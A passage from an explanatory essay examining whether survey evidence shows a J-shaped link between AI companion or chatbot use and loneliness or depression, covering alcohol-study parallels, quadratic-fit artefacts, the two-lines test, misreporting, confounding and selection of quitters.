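Other reviewers still accept a J-curve for some diseases. *A review of the relationship between dimensions of alcohol consumption* (2026) supports one for ischaemic heart disease, strokes caused by blocked arteries and type 2 diabetes, generally only in people who never binge. Only three of the 20 genetic studies of heart disease it examined had tested for a curve. The review concludes that this is too little evidence to refute the J-curve and recommends relying on cohort studies of heart disease for now. The two positions are compatible in principle,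 because a small benefit to the heart could be real but outweighed by cancers and injuries.

Researchers also disagree about whether to use total deaths as the main measure. The National Academies committee based its main conclusion on them. A 2025 commentary, as summarized by the Alcohol Research Group, urges federal agencies to give priority to deaths from particular causes. Several *Alcohol Intake and Health Study* researchers helped write it. Total deaths include many unrelated to alcohol, so they also reflect other differences between drinkers and abstainers. But adding up deaths cause by cause requires deciding which apparent benefits of drinking are real, which is itself disputed.

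The US dietary guidelines for 2020–2025 set limits of two drinks a day for men and one for women, and advised people who didn't drink not to start for any reason. The 2025–2030 edition, published in January 2026, drops the daily limits and tells adults to drink less for better health. UNATI's researchers expect to find that moderate drinking is no worse than abstaining, but they also won't encourage anyone to start.

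## Checking that the curve is there

None of the large surveys of AI use so far shows a clear J. In the debate about light drinking, by contrast, researchers saw the left arm of the curve in study after study and disagreed about its cause. People who expect a J for AI are mostly extrapolating from studies of teenagers and screens, and some of that evidence relies on a statistical method that can produce a J-shaped result from data that don't contain one.

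### Surveys that include non-users

A survey can show both arms of the curve only if it covers non-users and several levels of use. The survey by Perlis and colleagues covers both. In spring 2025, 54.4% of the US adults they surveyed said they never used AI, 13.9% had used it once or twice, 5.9% used it about once a month, 6.7% about once a week and 8.8% several times a week. Another 5.1% used it every day and 5.3% several times a day.

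The researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and type of neighbourhood. Daily users then scored 1.08 points higher than never-users on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire (95% interval 0.55 to 1.62), and people who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than never-users (0.35 to 1.37). These gaps are about 0.16 and 0.13 standard deviations. The intervals largely overlap, so there is no sign that symptoms rise further beyond daily use.

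Whether the curve has a left arm depends on the four lighter categories of use. In a J, people who used AI monthly or weekly, for example, would score lower than people who never used it. Perlis and colleagues plot the lighter categories but discuss only the daily ones. They don't claim a dip or test for one, though their sample is large enough to do so. Judging from the intervals for daily users, an estimate for the 1,227 monthly users should be accurate to within about half a point, and a left arm of 0.1 SD would be 0.67 points deep.

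The 2,891 people who had used AI only once or twice correspond to the occasional drinkers in the alcohol studies. If they were less depressed than people who had never used AI, AI itself would probably not be the reason.

Perlis and colleagues measured all AI use, not companionship specifically. Personal use was associated with slightly more depressive symptoms (0.31 points), but use for work or school was not. Lee (2026) argues in *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms* that "personal use" combines at least three things: solving practical problems, seeking advice or reassurance, and returning for company. Lee predicts that using AI for company will have the strongest link with depression and loneliness, especially where it replaces human contact. The association may not reflect an effect of AI, though. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent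 depressive outcomes* followed 3,109 US adults over time and found no significant association between frequent use and later changes in depression.

Latikka, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *Individual and well-being factors associated with social chatbot usage*, came closer to measuring companionship. In autumn 2023 they asked 5,663 adults in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland about using social chatbots as a form of friendship. Between 9% (Ireland) and 18% (Italy) did so. Users were more distressed than non-users in all six countries and lonelier in four. In France, users also had higher self-esteem.

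*Scientists observe "striking" link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the survey asked how often people used these chatbots, but that the researchers reduced the answers to user or non-user. That hides the shape of any curve, but users as a whole were more distressed than non-users, which counts against a J. Suppose nine in ten users were moderate and scored 1 point lower on distress than non-users. The remaining tenth would have to score more than 9 points above non-users for users as a whole to be more distressed. Moderate users could still be less distressed than non-users, forming the left arm of a J, if heavy users were more numerous or very badly off. There were only about 740 users across the six countries, including about 51 in Ireland, so splitting them by frequency would have given rough estimates.

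The nearest thing to a J comes from *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey of older people in Guangzhou. People who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, and the gap was larger among people with fewer human connections. Among the users, those who depended on it more emotionally were lonelier. These two results can't be joined into one curve running from non-users to dependent users, because they use different measures of dose. The first compares any use with none, and the second compares degrees of dependence after adjusting for how often people used the AI. Dependence can't stand in for amount of use, because someone could talk to a chatbot for hours without depending on it, or depend heavily on a short chat at bedtime.

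Surveys of more general use don't consistently link it to better or worse wellbeing, let alone show a curve. In *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026) used a March 2026 US Census Bureau survey of 6,238 workers and counted how many of eleven kinds of task each person did with AI. Each additional SD in the number of tasks was associated with 0.11 SD more life satisfaction, but also with a 13% higher prevalence of loneliness. The main models assumed that each additional task had the same association with the outcome, so they could not have shown a curve.

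*Beyond Frequency* found no association between how often Chinese university students used generative AI and their depressive symptoms. But students who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and the 19.3% who used it for chat or emotional companionship had slightly more. A flat line for total use can therefore hide opposite slopes for different kinds of use. If heavy users also have a different mix of purposes than light users, the line for total use could bend even if the line for each purpose is straight.

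Surveys about emotional support tend to find more distress among users than non-users. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* found that 35.3% of US adults used chatbots at least one day in a typical week to discuss or manage mental health concerns, and 5.5% were heavy users. People with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI this way. Distressed people have more reason to look for support, so this is weak evidence about whether chatbots help them. But the pattern is the opposite of the J's left arm, where non-users are more distressed than light users.

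### Surveys of users only

Two of the most detailed surveys of AI companionship include no non-users, so no statistical technique can show from their data whether non-users are lonelier than moderate users. Suppose moderate users score 17 on a loneliness scale and heavy users score 21. If non-users score 19, the curve is a J. If they score 17, loneliness is the same at no use and moderate use and rises only with heavy use. If they score 15, loneliness is higher at each level of use. A survey of users would produce identical data in all three cases. Researchers can extend a fitted curve back to zero use, but the score it gives for non-users is a guess.

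Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US users of Character.AI for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which they had earlier circulated as *The Rise of AI Companions*. All respondents had used the platform for over a month and talked with at least three characters. More intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing (coefficient 0.27), while using chatbots mainly for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing (−0.48).

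The researchers also found that the gap in wellbeing between companionship users and others widened as use became more intensive. The coefficient for intensity was 0.30 among people with other main purposes and 0.31 lower, or roughly zero, among people who came mainly for companionship. The gap therefore widened because wellbeing was higher among the more intensive users in the rest of the sample, while it was level among companionship users. These coefficients don't suggest a right arm, in which heavy companionship use does harm. However, the level line is uncertain because only 11.8% of the sample gave companionship as their main purpose, and the straight-line models would miss a rise followed by a fall.

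Part of the positive link may come from the intensity scale. Two of its seven items measure behaviour (time per day and number of chatbots). The other five measure how emotionally connected people feel to their chatbots and how far chatbots have become part of their routine. People who tend to give positive answers would score high on both intensity and wellbeing. The link between intensity and wellbeing disappeared in the model for the 237 people who donated their chat histories (−0.08, interval −0.27 to 0.12).

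*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular users of AI companions and found little connection between how much people used companions and how lonely they were. Loneliness had a correlation of 0.10 with session length and 0.05 with frequency of use, and only the first was statistically significant. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation in loneliness between people. Session length no longer predicted loneliness after adjustment for personality, social network, problematic chatbot use and other factors. However, long sessions might cause problematic use, so adjusting for it could have removed part of a real effect.

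Liu and colleagues' clusters don't suggest a right arm either. The "fulfilled dependent users", 18% of the sample, had the longest sessions and below-average loneliness, while the "lonely light users" were among the loneliest. But few people had sessions long enough to test for a right arm. More than three-quarters had sessions of half an hour or less, and only about 1% had sessions longer than four hours.

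### The screen-time curves behind the expectation

The digital-media surveys are much larger and include non-users, and some do show a curve. Przybylski and Weinstein announced their analysis plan before testing the Goldilocks hypothesis on about 120,000 adolescents, and they adjusted for gender, ethnicity and economic background. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teens Unlikely to Be Harmed by Moderate Digital Screen Use*, weekday wellbeing peaked at 1 hour 40 minutes for video games, 1 hour 57 minutes for smartphones, 3 hours 41 minutes for watching videos and 4 hours 17 minutes for computers. The weekend peak for games was 3 hours 35 minutes, the Oxford Internet Institute reports.

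Exact figures such as 1 hour 57 minutes come from calculating the peak of a fitted curve. They don't mean that teenagers with two hours of phone use were measurably worse off than those with slightly less. The peak also shifts at weekends, so it isn't a fixed property of the technology. Przybylski and Weinstein suggest that an hour of gaming displaces more on weekdays, which offer more opportunities for socialising and learning.

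Singh and colleagues (2026) studied 100,991 Australian students in grades 4 to 12. HealthDay's *Moderate social media use tied to the best well-being outcomes in teens* reports that they found a U-shaped link between after-school social media use and low wellbeing. In grades 7 to 9, the heaviest users had higher odds of low wellbeing than moderate users, 3.13 times as high for girls and 2.25 times as high for boys. In grades 10 to 12, non-users also had higher odds than moderate users, 1.79 times as high for girls and 3.00 times as high for boys. If 10% of moderate users had low wellbeing, an odds ratio of 3.00 would mean that 25% of non-users did.

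The left arm is much larger here than in the other surveys. It appears in the later grades, when a boy who uses no social media is probably unusual among his classmates. The pattern could mean that staying off social media becomes more harmful as friends join, or equally that the few boys who stay off it differ from their classmates in other ways.

*Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use* (Twenge, Diomino and Rio, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, gives average life satisfaction at every level of use. The data come from PISA, a school survey run by the OECD. In 2022, over 270,000 students aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries reported how long they browsed social networks on a typical weekday and rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10.

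| Hours a day | Girls: average (SD) | Girls: share | Boys: average (SD) | Boys: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.40 (2.95) | 5.7% | 7.09 (2.83) | 8.7% |
| Under 1 | 6.71 (2.54) | 16.8% | 7.39 (2.38) | 22.8% |
| 1 to 3 | 6.64 (2.33) | 36.2% | 7.38 (2.22) | 34.8% |
| 3 to 5 | 6.40 (2.41) | 22.9% | 7.29 (2.36) | 18.8% |
| 5 to 7 | 6.26 (2.57) | 10.7% | 7.29 (2.54) | 8.5% |
| Over 7 | 6.07 (2.88) | 7.8% | 7.20 (2.88) | 6.4% |

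The girls' averages form an upside-down J. Satisfaction is 0.31 points higher among light users than non-users, then falls by twice that amount with heavier use. The initial rise is about 0.12 SD in both sexes, but the boys' decline is smaller, and their non-users are the least satisfied group. These averages are unadjusted, and Twenge and colleagues note that PISA has no measure of family income. They suggest that some non-users in poorer countries may be dissatisfied because of deprivation.

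The peak also varies by region. Among girls in Asia, satisfaction was highest at one to three hours a day on social networks. Among boys in the Middle East and North Africa, it was highest at five to seven hours, although the differences there were small. Because the peak ranges from under one hour to more than five, it is a poor guide to how much anyone should use social networks.

Non-users' answers varied more than light users' answers, as the standard deviations in the table show. Non-users were more likely to give low ratings (0 to 4) but also more likely to give a perfect 10. In most regions, girls who didn't use social media were the most likely to be completely satisfied. Light use would therefore look better than none to a researcher who counted unhappy girls, but counting completely satisfied girls would usually give the opposite result.

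A likely explanation is that the non-users include very different people. Some may have full lives and little interest in social media, while others are isolated or can't afford a phone. Their average describes neither group well. The left arm of the curve is no reason for a contented non-user to start. An isolated non-user might benefit, but the survey can't show this because it doesn't identify which teenagers were isolated or record what happened to those who started. Non-users of AI companions may be similarly mixed.

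### How a quadratic can invent a turn

Researchers usually test for a J or a U by fitting a quadratic,

y = a + bx + cx²,

where x is the amount of use and y is the outcome. If c differs significantly from zero, they conclude that the relationship is curved, and they put the turning point at x = −b ÷ 2c. But a parabola always turns somewhere. Data that bend without turning can therefore produce a significant c and a turning point well inside the range of the data.

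Suppose wellbeing follows y = 1 − e^(−x), which rises quickly and then flattens but never falls. The best-fitting quadratic through its values at x = 0, 1, 2, ..., 10 peaks near 6.7 and then drops from 1.10 to 0.89, while the true values rise from 0.999 to almost 1. The squared term is statistically significant (p is about 0.005) even with only eleven points. Someone who trusted the fitted curve would tell people at 9 or 10 to cut down, although cutting down would gain them nothing.

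The same problem can create a left arm. Suppose loneliness stays the same for the first five hours of daily use and then rises by 1 point for each additional hour, so heavy use is harmful but moderate use has no benefit. The best-fitting quadratic through the values at 0 to 10 hours starts at 0.17, falls to −0.23 at about two hours and then climbs to more than 5. This J-shaped curve makes it look as if people who use AI for two hours a day are 0.4 points less lonely than people who don't use it. The dip appears because a quadratic that curves to fit the steep rise on the right must also curve on the left, where the true relationship is flat.

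Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist known for exposing faulty statistics, has campaigned against using the quadratic test to diagnose a U-shape. Data Colada, the blog he writes with colleagues, reviewed about a dozen papers in economics and psychology, and all of them used it. Simonsohn (2017) argues in *Two-lines* that the test can't diagnose a U-shape. His journal article *Two Lines* shows that in some circumstances it gives a false positive every time, for example when y is the logarithm of x. Data Colada has since raised the same objection to a fitted curve linking creativity to AI involvement.

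Fitting a straight line to the data can hide a curve. For boys in Central and Eastern Europe, Twenge and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.01 between social media use and life satisfaction. Yet the heaviest users among them were 59% more likely than light users to report low satisfaction.

### The two-lines test

Simonsohn's alternative tests the two arms separately. The early version works like this for a bad outcome:

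1. Fit a quadratic and find where it reaches its minimum.
2. Fit a straight line to the data up to that point and another to the data beyond it.
3. Test whether the second line slopes up and is statistically significant.

The last step tests only the right arm, so to establish a J, an analyst also has to show that the first line has a statistically significant downward slope. The analyst now uses the quadratic only as a guide to where to divide the data. In Simonsohn's later version, the analyst chooses the dividing point differently, to give more data to whichever side would otherwise have the weaker test.

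The test gives the right answer in both examples. In the levelling-off example, wellbeing rises on both sides of 6.7, so there is no turn. In the example with harm after five hours, the first line is flat and only the second slopes up, so the curve has no left arm. Przybylski and Weinstein's data partly fail the same kind of check, since wellbeing didn't always rise below the turning point.

The two-lines test needs plenty of people on both sides of the dividing point. In the PISA data, only about 6% of girls and 9% of boys were non-users. In a smaller survey with the same shares, the left-hand line would often not be statistically significant even if the J were real, so failing the test doesn't prove there is no J. The test also can't reliably identify the best dose, because the dividing point is chosen to make the comparison work, not to estimate that dose.

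The most serious difficulty with AI use is that non-users may not belong on the same line as users. Suppose non-users score 20 on loneliness and people who use a chatbot for one, two or three hours a week all score 18. If the four groups are the same size, a line through them falls by 0.6 points an hour. With enough data that slope would be significant, and the left arm of the curve would pass the test, even though the whole drop lies between zero hours and one. The same pattern made researchers suspicious of the alcohol curve. An analyst can detect it by comparing non-users with the lightest users, then refitting the left-hand line to users alone.

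Even a J that passes all these checks is still only an association, because different kinds of people may choose different amounts of use.

### How categories change the curve

Survey researchers often merge levels of use to get larger groups, which can remove a left arm or create one. In the PISA data, girls who used no social media had an average satisfaction of 6.40, those who used it for less than an hour averaged 6.71, and those who used it for one to three hours averaged 6.64. Merging the first two groups as "low users" would give an average of 6.63, almost the same as the third group's. The left arm would disappear, and the chart would show satisfaction holding steady up to three hours and then falling.

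The same thing happens when Perlis and colleagues compare daily users with everybody else. Daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression, but 61% of the comparison group had never used AI and the rest used it anywhere from once or twice to several times a week. The comparison gives the public a simple figure, but because it combines these groups, it can't show a J even if there is one.

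Researchers can just as easily create a left arm if they choose the category boundaries after seeing the results. With seven levels of use, they can define "moderate" in many ways, and one of the resulting groups may by chance show better wellbeing than non-users. The risk is lower if they fix the categories in advance and publish an estimate, with its uncertainty, for every level.

The kind of people in each category can also change over time. In autumn 2023, somebody who used a chatbot as a friend was an early adopter. Bather and colleagues estimated that 52% of US workers had used AI in their jobs by March 2026. As AI becomes ordinary, the people who never use it become a smaller and probably more unusual group. The left arm of the J could appear in a series of surveys only because the non-users had changed.

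### Errors in reported use

Nearly all these studies rely on people's own reports of how much they use technology. In the Science Media Centre's expert reaction to the survey by Perlis and colleagues, the psychologist Chris Ferguson says depressed people are known to overestimate their technology use, which creates false correlations. David Ellis, a behavioural scientist at the University of Bath, says self-reports are a poor measure of smartphone and social media use and will be just as poor for AI use. He thinks correcting the problem might reduce the already small association with depression to zero.

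If lonely people overestimate their AI use, that alone could produce a J-shaped curve. Suppose a survey covers non-users, 1,000 moderate users and 200 heavy users, and each group averages 18 on a loneliness scale. If 100 very lonely moderate users, who average 26, report that they are heavy users, the 900 people left in the moderate group average 17.1. The heavy group grows to 300 and averages 20.7. The non-users stay at 18, because most people who have never used a chatbot know that they haven't. The survey would show loneliness of 18, 17.1 and 20.7 at no, moderate and heavy use, even though average loneliness is the same at every level of actual use.

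Under-reporting can also create a left arm, and people may well be embarrassed to admit to having an AI girlfriend or boyfriend. Suppose non-users and moderate users both average 18, heavy users average 23, and one in ten of the people who say they never use AI companions is actually a heavy user. The reported non-users then average 18.5. If the scale has an SD of 5, that half-point gap is 0.1 SD, which is as large as many of the associations in this field.

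Errors in measuring AI use that are unrelated to mood usually make differences in wellbeing look smaller. If a study often mistakes heavy users for moderate users and vice versa, the groups' averages move closer together and the right arm of the J looks shallower than it is. The effect on the curve depends on who makes the errors, and a larger sample doesn't remove them.

Some errors come from how people fill in questionnaires. Twenge and colleagues note that "more than 7 hours" and "10 out of 10" are each the highest option on their scale. A student who ticks the highest option every time would count as a very satisfied heavy user. Such students might explain why heavy users, like non-users, so often chose the top satisfaction score.

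People may also misreport whether they use chatbots for companionship. When Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users for their one main purpose, 11.8% chose companionship. But when users described their relationship with their favourite chatbot in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of those who donated their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that an AI classifier labelled as companionship. Depending on the measure, the exposed group could be an eighth of the sample or nearly all of it, and many people counted as unexposed in a survey may talk to a chatbot much as companionship users do.

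Conversation logs would solve some of these problems, because they show when people talked, for how long and about what, without relying on memory. Lee recommends that researchers collect them from consenting users, but notes that researchers who don't work with chatbot developers have trouble getting access. Logs can also be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues' donors chose which conversations to share, and the logs covered a single platform. A person who looks like a light user of Character.AI may spend the evening talking to ChatGPT. Non-users have no logs, so for the left arm of the curve researchers still have to ask people whether they use AI for company and trust those who say no.

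## How a J appears when AI has no effect

A survey could show a J even if AI companionship changed nobody's loneliness and everybody reported their AI use and loneliness accurately. This happens if different kinds of people settle at different levels of use. An invented population can illustrate the arithmetic, and surveys of real users suggest which parts of the example are realistic.

### A thousand people and no effect

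Suppose 1,000 people answer a loneliness questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The 600 who are settled score 40, the 250 who are disadvantaged or ill score 55, and the 150 who are lonely and seeking company score 65. AI has no effect, so each person would have the same score at any level of use. But the groups differ in how much they use it.

| Group | Loneliness | Non-users | Moderate users | Heavy users |
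|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 40 | 300 | 280 | 20 |
| Disadvantaged or ill | 55 | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Lonely and seeking company | 65 | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Everyone | 47.5 | 540 | 360 | 100 |

The average loneliness at each level of use is the total of the scores divided by the number of people:

- Non-users: (300 × 40 + 200 × 55 + 40 × 65) ÷ 540 = 25,600 ÷ 540 = 47.4
- Moderate users: (280 × 40 + 40 × 55 + 40 × 65) ÷ 360 = 16,000 ÷ 360 = 44.4
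- Heavy users: (20 × 40 + 10 × 55 + 70 × 65) ÷ 100 = 5,900 ÷ 100 = 59.0

These averages form a J. Moderate users score about 3 points lower than non-users, and heavy users score almost 15 points higher than moderate users. The left arm appears because disadvantaged or ill people make up 37% of non-users but only 11% of moderate users. The right arm appears because people seeking company make up 70% of heavy users.

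Suppose that the 40 lonely non-users had tried AI and quit. Like former drinkers in many alcohol studies, they are counted with people who never started. Removing them lowers the non-users' average to 23,000 ÷ 500 = 46.0 and shrinks the left-arm gap from about 3.0 points to 1.6. The remaining gap exists because disadvantaged people are still far more common among those who have never used AI.

The gap closes when people are compared within the settled and disadvantaged groups. Settled people score 40 whether they use AI moderately or not at all, and disadvantaged people score 55 either way. Without the quitters, however, the lonely group has no non-users to compare with, so the survey can't show how AI affects lonely people.

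Comparing people within each group, with quitters still counted as non-users, gives the right answer here only because AI did the quitters no harm. If it had raised their loneliness from 65 to 70 before they left, the lonely non-users would average 70 and the lonely moderate users 65. AI would seem to reduce loneliness by 5 points when it had actually made people lonelier. Researchers therefore need to separate out the quitters, though that alone isn't enough.

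Partial adjustment can also mislead. Surveys often record income and health but seldom record whether someone was looking for company. Suppose a researcher removes people who quit AI and compares only those who are neither disadvantaged nor ill. People who have never used AI average 40.0, while moderate users average 43.1 because 40 of the 320 are lonely people seeking company. The adjustment has therefore replaced the false benefit with a false harm of about the same size.

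### Six ways to bend the curve

The table shows how several mechanisms would change the comparison if AI had no effect.

| Mechanism | Moderate use compared with none | Heavy use compared with moderate | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely people seek out AI | Looks worse if they use it moderately | Looks worse if they use it heavily | Some, mainly for emotional support |
| Unhappy users leave and count as non-users | Looks better | Depends on which users leave | People leave, but their mood is mostly unknown |
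| Poverty, age or disability keeps people away | Looks better if those people are lonelier | Little change | Income and age gaps in chatbot use; conjecture for disability |
| Moderate users lead orderly lives | Looks better | Looks worse | Conjecture |
| A survey recruits only current users | Can't be seen | Depends on who has already left | Common in this research |
| Researchers adjust for time with friends | Looks better if AI use reduces that time | Looks better for the same reason | Plausible, but unproven |

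### Who the non-users are

About half of US adults never use a chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 41% of people with lower incomes used chatbots, compared with 66% of people with upper incomes. Use also fell with age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those 65 and over.

If poverty makes people lonelier, the income gap adds lonely people to the non-users and helps create a left arm. The age gap may have the opposite effect. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) compared chatbot users aged 18 to 24 with users aged 48 to 54. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, the younger group averaged 5.68 and the older group 4.88. If older non-users are also less lonely than young adults, they lower the non-users' average loneliness and make a left arm less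 likely. The study can't show whether people in their eighties are also less lonely than young adults.

Many non-users also avoid chatbots by choice. In the Pew survey, six in ten cited lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third cited not knowing how to use them. People with no interest in chatbots may be content.

These figures are for chatbots in general, and the pattern for emotional support is different. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of 1,805 US adults under 50, found no consistent link between income or education and using AI for mental health support. People outside the labour force had half the odds of using it this way, but that category combined unemployed people with students, homemakers and retirees. The researchers recruited from an online panel, so they missed the most excluded people, those who can't get online at all. Such surveys may therefore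 understate the left arm of the J that exclusion creates.

The best test of the exclusion explanation is the survey of older people in Guangzhou, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, which found that people who used AI for company were less lonely. Among non-users, 31% had no more than primary education, compared with 18% of users, and non-users were less confident with smartphone apps. But adjusting for education, income, health, digital confidence and other circumstances widened the loneliness gap from 0.86 to 0.95 points on a scale from 3 to 9. Disability doesn't explain the gap either, because about one in six people in each group had difficulty with daily activities.

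Two details make it less likely that the gap reflects a real benefit. First, the gap is very large. In the full model, users with average social networks were 1.18 points less lonely than similar non-users, while people bereaved in the past year were 0.86 points lonelier than others. It is hard to believe that chatting with an app reduces loneliness more than a recent bereavement increases it, especially when 36% of the users chatted less than once a week. Second, loneliness hardly varied with how often users chatted, at least before the researchers adjusted for emotional dependence. Each step up in frequency went with a difference of 0.03 points (95% interval −0.27 to 0.34). The whole drop came between no use and any use, as with occasional drinkers. Some unmeasured trait, such as curiosity or an active outlook, may lead people both to try AI and to feel less lonely.

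Current non-users also include people who have quit, and there may be many of them. When Zhang and colleagues followed up with their Character.AI users after about a year, 108 of the 439 who answered, about a quarter, had stopped. This doesn't count anyone who quit in the first month. Lighter users were more likely to quit.

People stop using AI companions for different reasons. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who quit Character.AI because they regretted the time they had lost, and others who quit because they found it too censored. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of 16 young adults, describes some who relied less on their AI partners once exams were over or their offline social life picked up. Unhappy quitters make non-users look lonelier, which makes the left arm of the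 J more pronounced, while quitters who have recovered make non-users look less lonely.

Nobody has established which kind of quitter is more common. Zhang and colleagues' main results were similar with and without the 108 quitters, so quitters don't seem to have driven the link between AI use and lower wellbeing in that study. But the study had no group of people who had never used AI, so we can't tell from it how quitters would affect a comparison with that group.

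For now, quitters probably distort population surveys less than they do in the worked example. In the Pew survey, one in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support. If a quarter of the people who had ever started had stopped, a population of 1,000 would contain 100 current users and about 33 quitters, who would make up less than 4% of the 900 non-users. If the quitters scored 65 and the other non-users scored 46, the quitters would raise the non-users' average by 0.7 points, half as much as in the example. The distortion will grow as more people try AI companions and give them up.

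### Who the moderate users are

Moderate use could be a sign of an orderly life. Somebody who chats for twenty minutes and then stops may also sleep regularly, keep up with friends and finish work on time. Those habits would lower loneliness in the middle of the curve, so people who use AI less or more would look lonelier by comparison, even if AI had no effect. Researchers suspect something similar about light drinkers, but for AI companionship it remains a conjecture.

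The closest evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that moderate users do best because they have the most orderly lives. The daily users surveyed by Perlis and colleagues had more education and income than everyone else, yet reported more depressive symptoms. If moderate users had the most orderly lives, we might expect them to have the most education and income. The explanation would therefore have to rest on something the survey didn't measure, such as self-control or regular sleep.

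A simpler possibility is that people who use AI moderately have moderate problems. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, two-thirds of the people who used AI for mental health support did so on only one or two days a week. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026), none of the 73 Belgian students who had used chatbots this way did so daily, and more than two-thirds did so rarely. Most talked about personal concerns or situations in their social lives. A student who asks ChatGPT about one quarrel with a flatmate needs less support than somebody who returns every night. If people use AI in proportion to their troubles, light users will be better off than heavy users even if the conversations have no effect.

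If people turn to AI for support because they have troubles, this produces a right arm but not a left one, because people without troubles would have no reason to use AI for support. For a left arm, some non-users must be worse off than moderate users but still not turn to AI, whether because they lack access, distrust it, or have tried it and stopped.

### Who the heavy users are

Distress seems to be especially common among heavy users. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, people who had thought about suicide in the past year were no more likely than others to use AI for mental health support, but they had 2.42 times the odds of using it heavily (95% interval 1.49 to 3.95). Only 99 people met the study's definition of heavy use, so the size of this difference is uncertain. The study found no clear evidence that people without a close friend to confide in used AI more.

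*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, a survey of 952 people, found only the right side of a J, where the heaviest users report more distress. On a measure of distress from psychosis-like experiences, people who had used generative AI scored about the same as people who never had (13.9 and 13.1). Among users, those who used it several times a day averaged 21.8, compared with 12.7 for the rest. Reverse causation may explain part of this difference, because people can feel disconnected before they start using AI more.

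Loneliness has a weaker link with how much people use chatbots overall, and most chatbot use has little to do with companionship. Greenwood and Shang found no link among their 361 users, although lonelier people were slightly more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans (a correlation of 0.11).

Loneliness probably draws people more strongly to products built for companionship. In *Loneliness to consumption intention*, 49% of 393 regular users of emotional companion apps said their main purpose was comfort or relief from loneliness. Only 12% of Bernaerts and colleagues' students used AI for company or to feel less lonely. Their most common reasons for choosing AI were that it was always available (63%) and easier to talk to than a real person (47%). A curve for companion apps may therefore have a steeper right arm than a curve for general assistants, even if neither product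 affects loneliness.

People who use AI for support are often getting human help too. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Those who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician had 1.89 times the odds of doing so. More than half of the students in Bernaerts and colleagues' study had been in psychological treatment. A history of treatment can bias a comparison in either direction. It may indicate more serious problems, which would make AI look harmful, but the treatment may also help, and that benefit could be wrongly attributed to AI.

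### Surveys that leave people out

Many studies of AI companionship recruit only current users, and some require a minimum amount of use. *Digital Companionship* (2025) required participants to have used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week for at least a month. *Loneliness to consumption intention* required use at least twice a week. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 adults for the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) to find and survey 1,000 who used AI for emotional or social purposes.

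These rules can distort the right arm of the J as well as remove the left one. If the people upset by heavy use have already quit, the remaining heavy users are the ones who tolerate it, and heavy use looks safer than it is. If people have quit because their lives improved, those who remain are the ones still in difficulty, and heavy use looks more harmful than it is. Requiring a minimum amount of use strengthens this selection because it also excludes people who have cut down below the minimum without quitting.

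Combining a survey of AI users with figures for the general public can create the left arm of a J. In the worked example, such a survey would find average loneliness scores of 44.4 among moderate users and 59.0 among heavy users. If a researcher then used the whole population's average of 47.5 to represent non-users, the results would form a J. Moderate users would seem about 3 points less lonely than non-users, although AI had not affected their loneliness.

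Some researchers recruit non-users and then exclude them. Bernaerts and colleagues recruited 181 students but excluded 108 who had never used AI for mental health support. Asking all 181 how lonely they were would have provided a small comparison group from the same course, and a question about past use could have identified those who had quit.

### Adjusting for time with friends

Adjusting for things that came before AI use, such as childhood poverty or an earlier illness, removes bias. Over-adjustment means adjusting for something that AI use itself changes, and the most important example is time with friends. If heavy use leaves people lonelier by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends, comparing heavy and moderate users who spend equal time with friends hides that harm. If chatbots give shy people the confidence to go out, the same adjustment hides a benefit.

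Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensively spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. After the researchers accounted for in-person time, the remaining link between intensity and wellbeing was no longer statistically significant. Heavy use could still be harmful, because if AI use displaced time with people, that displacement is part of its effect.

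The researchers treat displacement as a route by which AI may do harm and say that it "mainly" explains the link, but in their estimates in-person time accounts for only about a quarter of it. Per SD of intensity, the path through in-person time accounts for −0.02 SD of wellbeing. The remaining link is larger, at −0.06 SD, though not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

The study also can't show that displacement happened, because it measured in-person time only at the follow-up, together with AI use and wellbeing. People may have had less in-person time first and turned to AI as a result. In that case in-person time would be a confounder, and adjusting for it would remove a bias. If AI use came first and reduced in-person time, the same adjustment would remove part of the effect.

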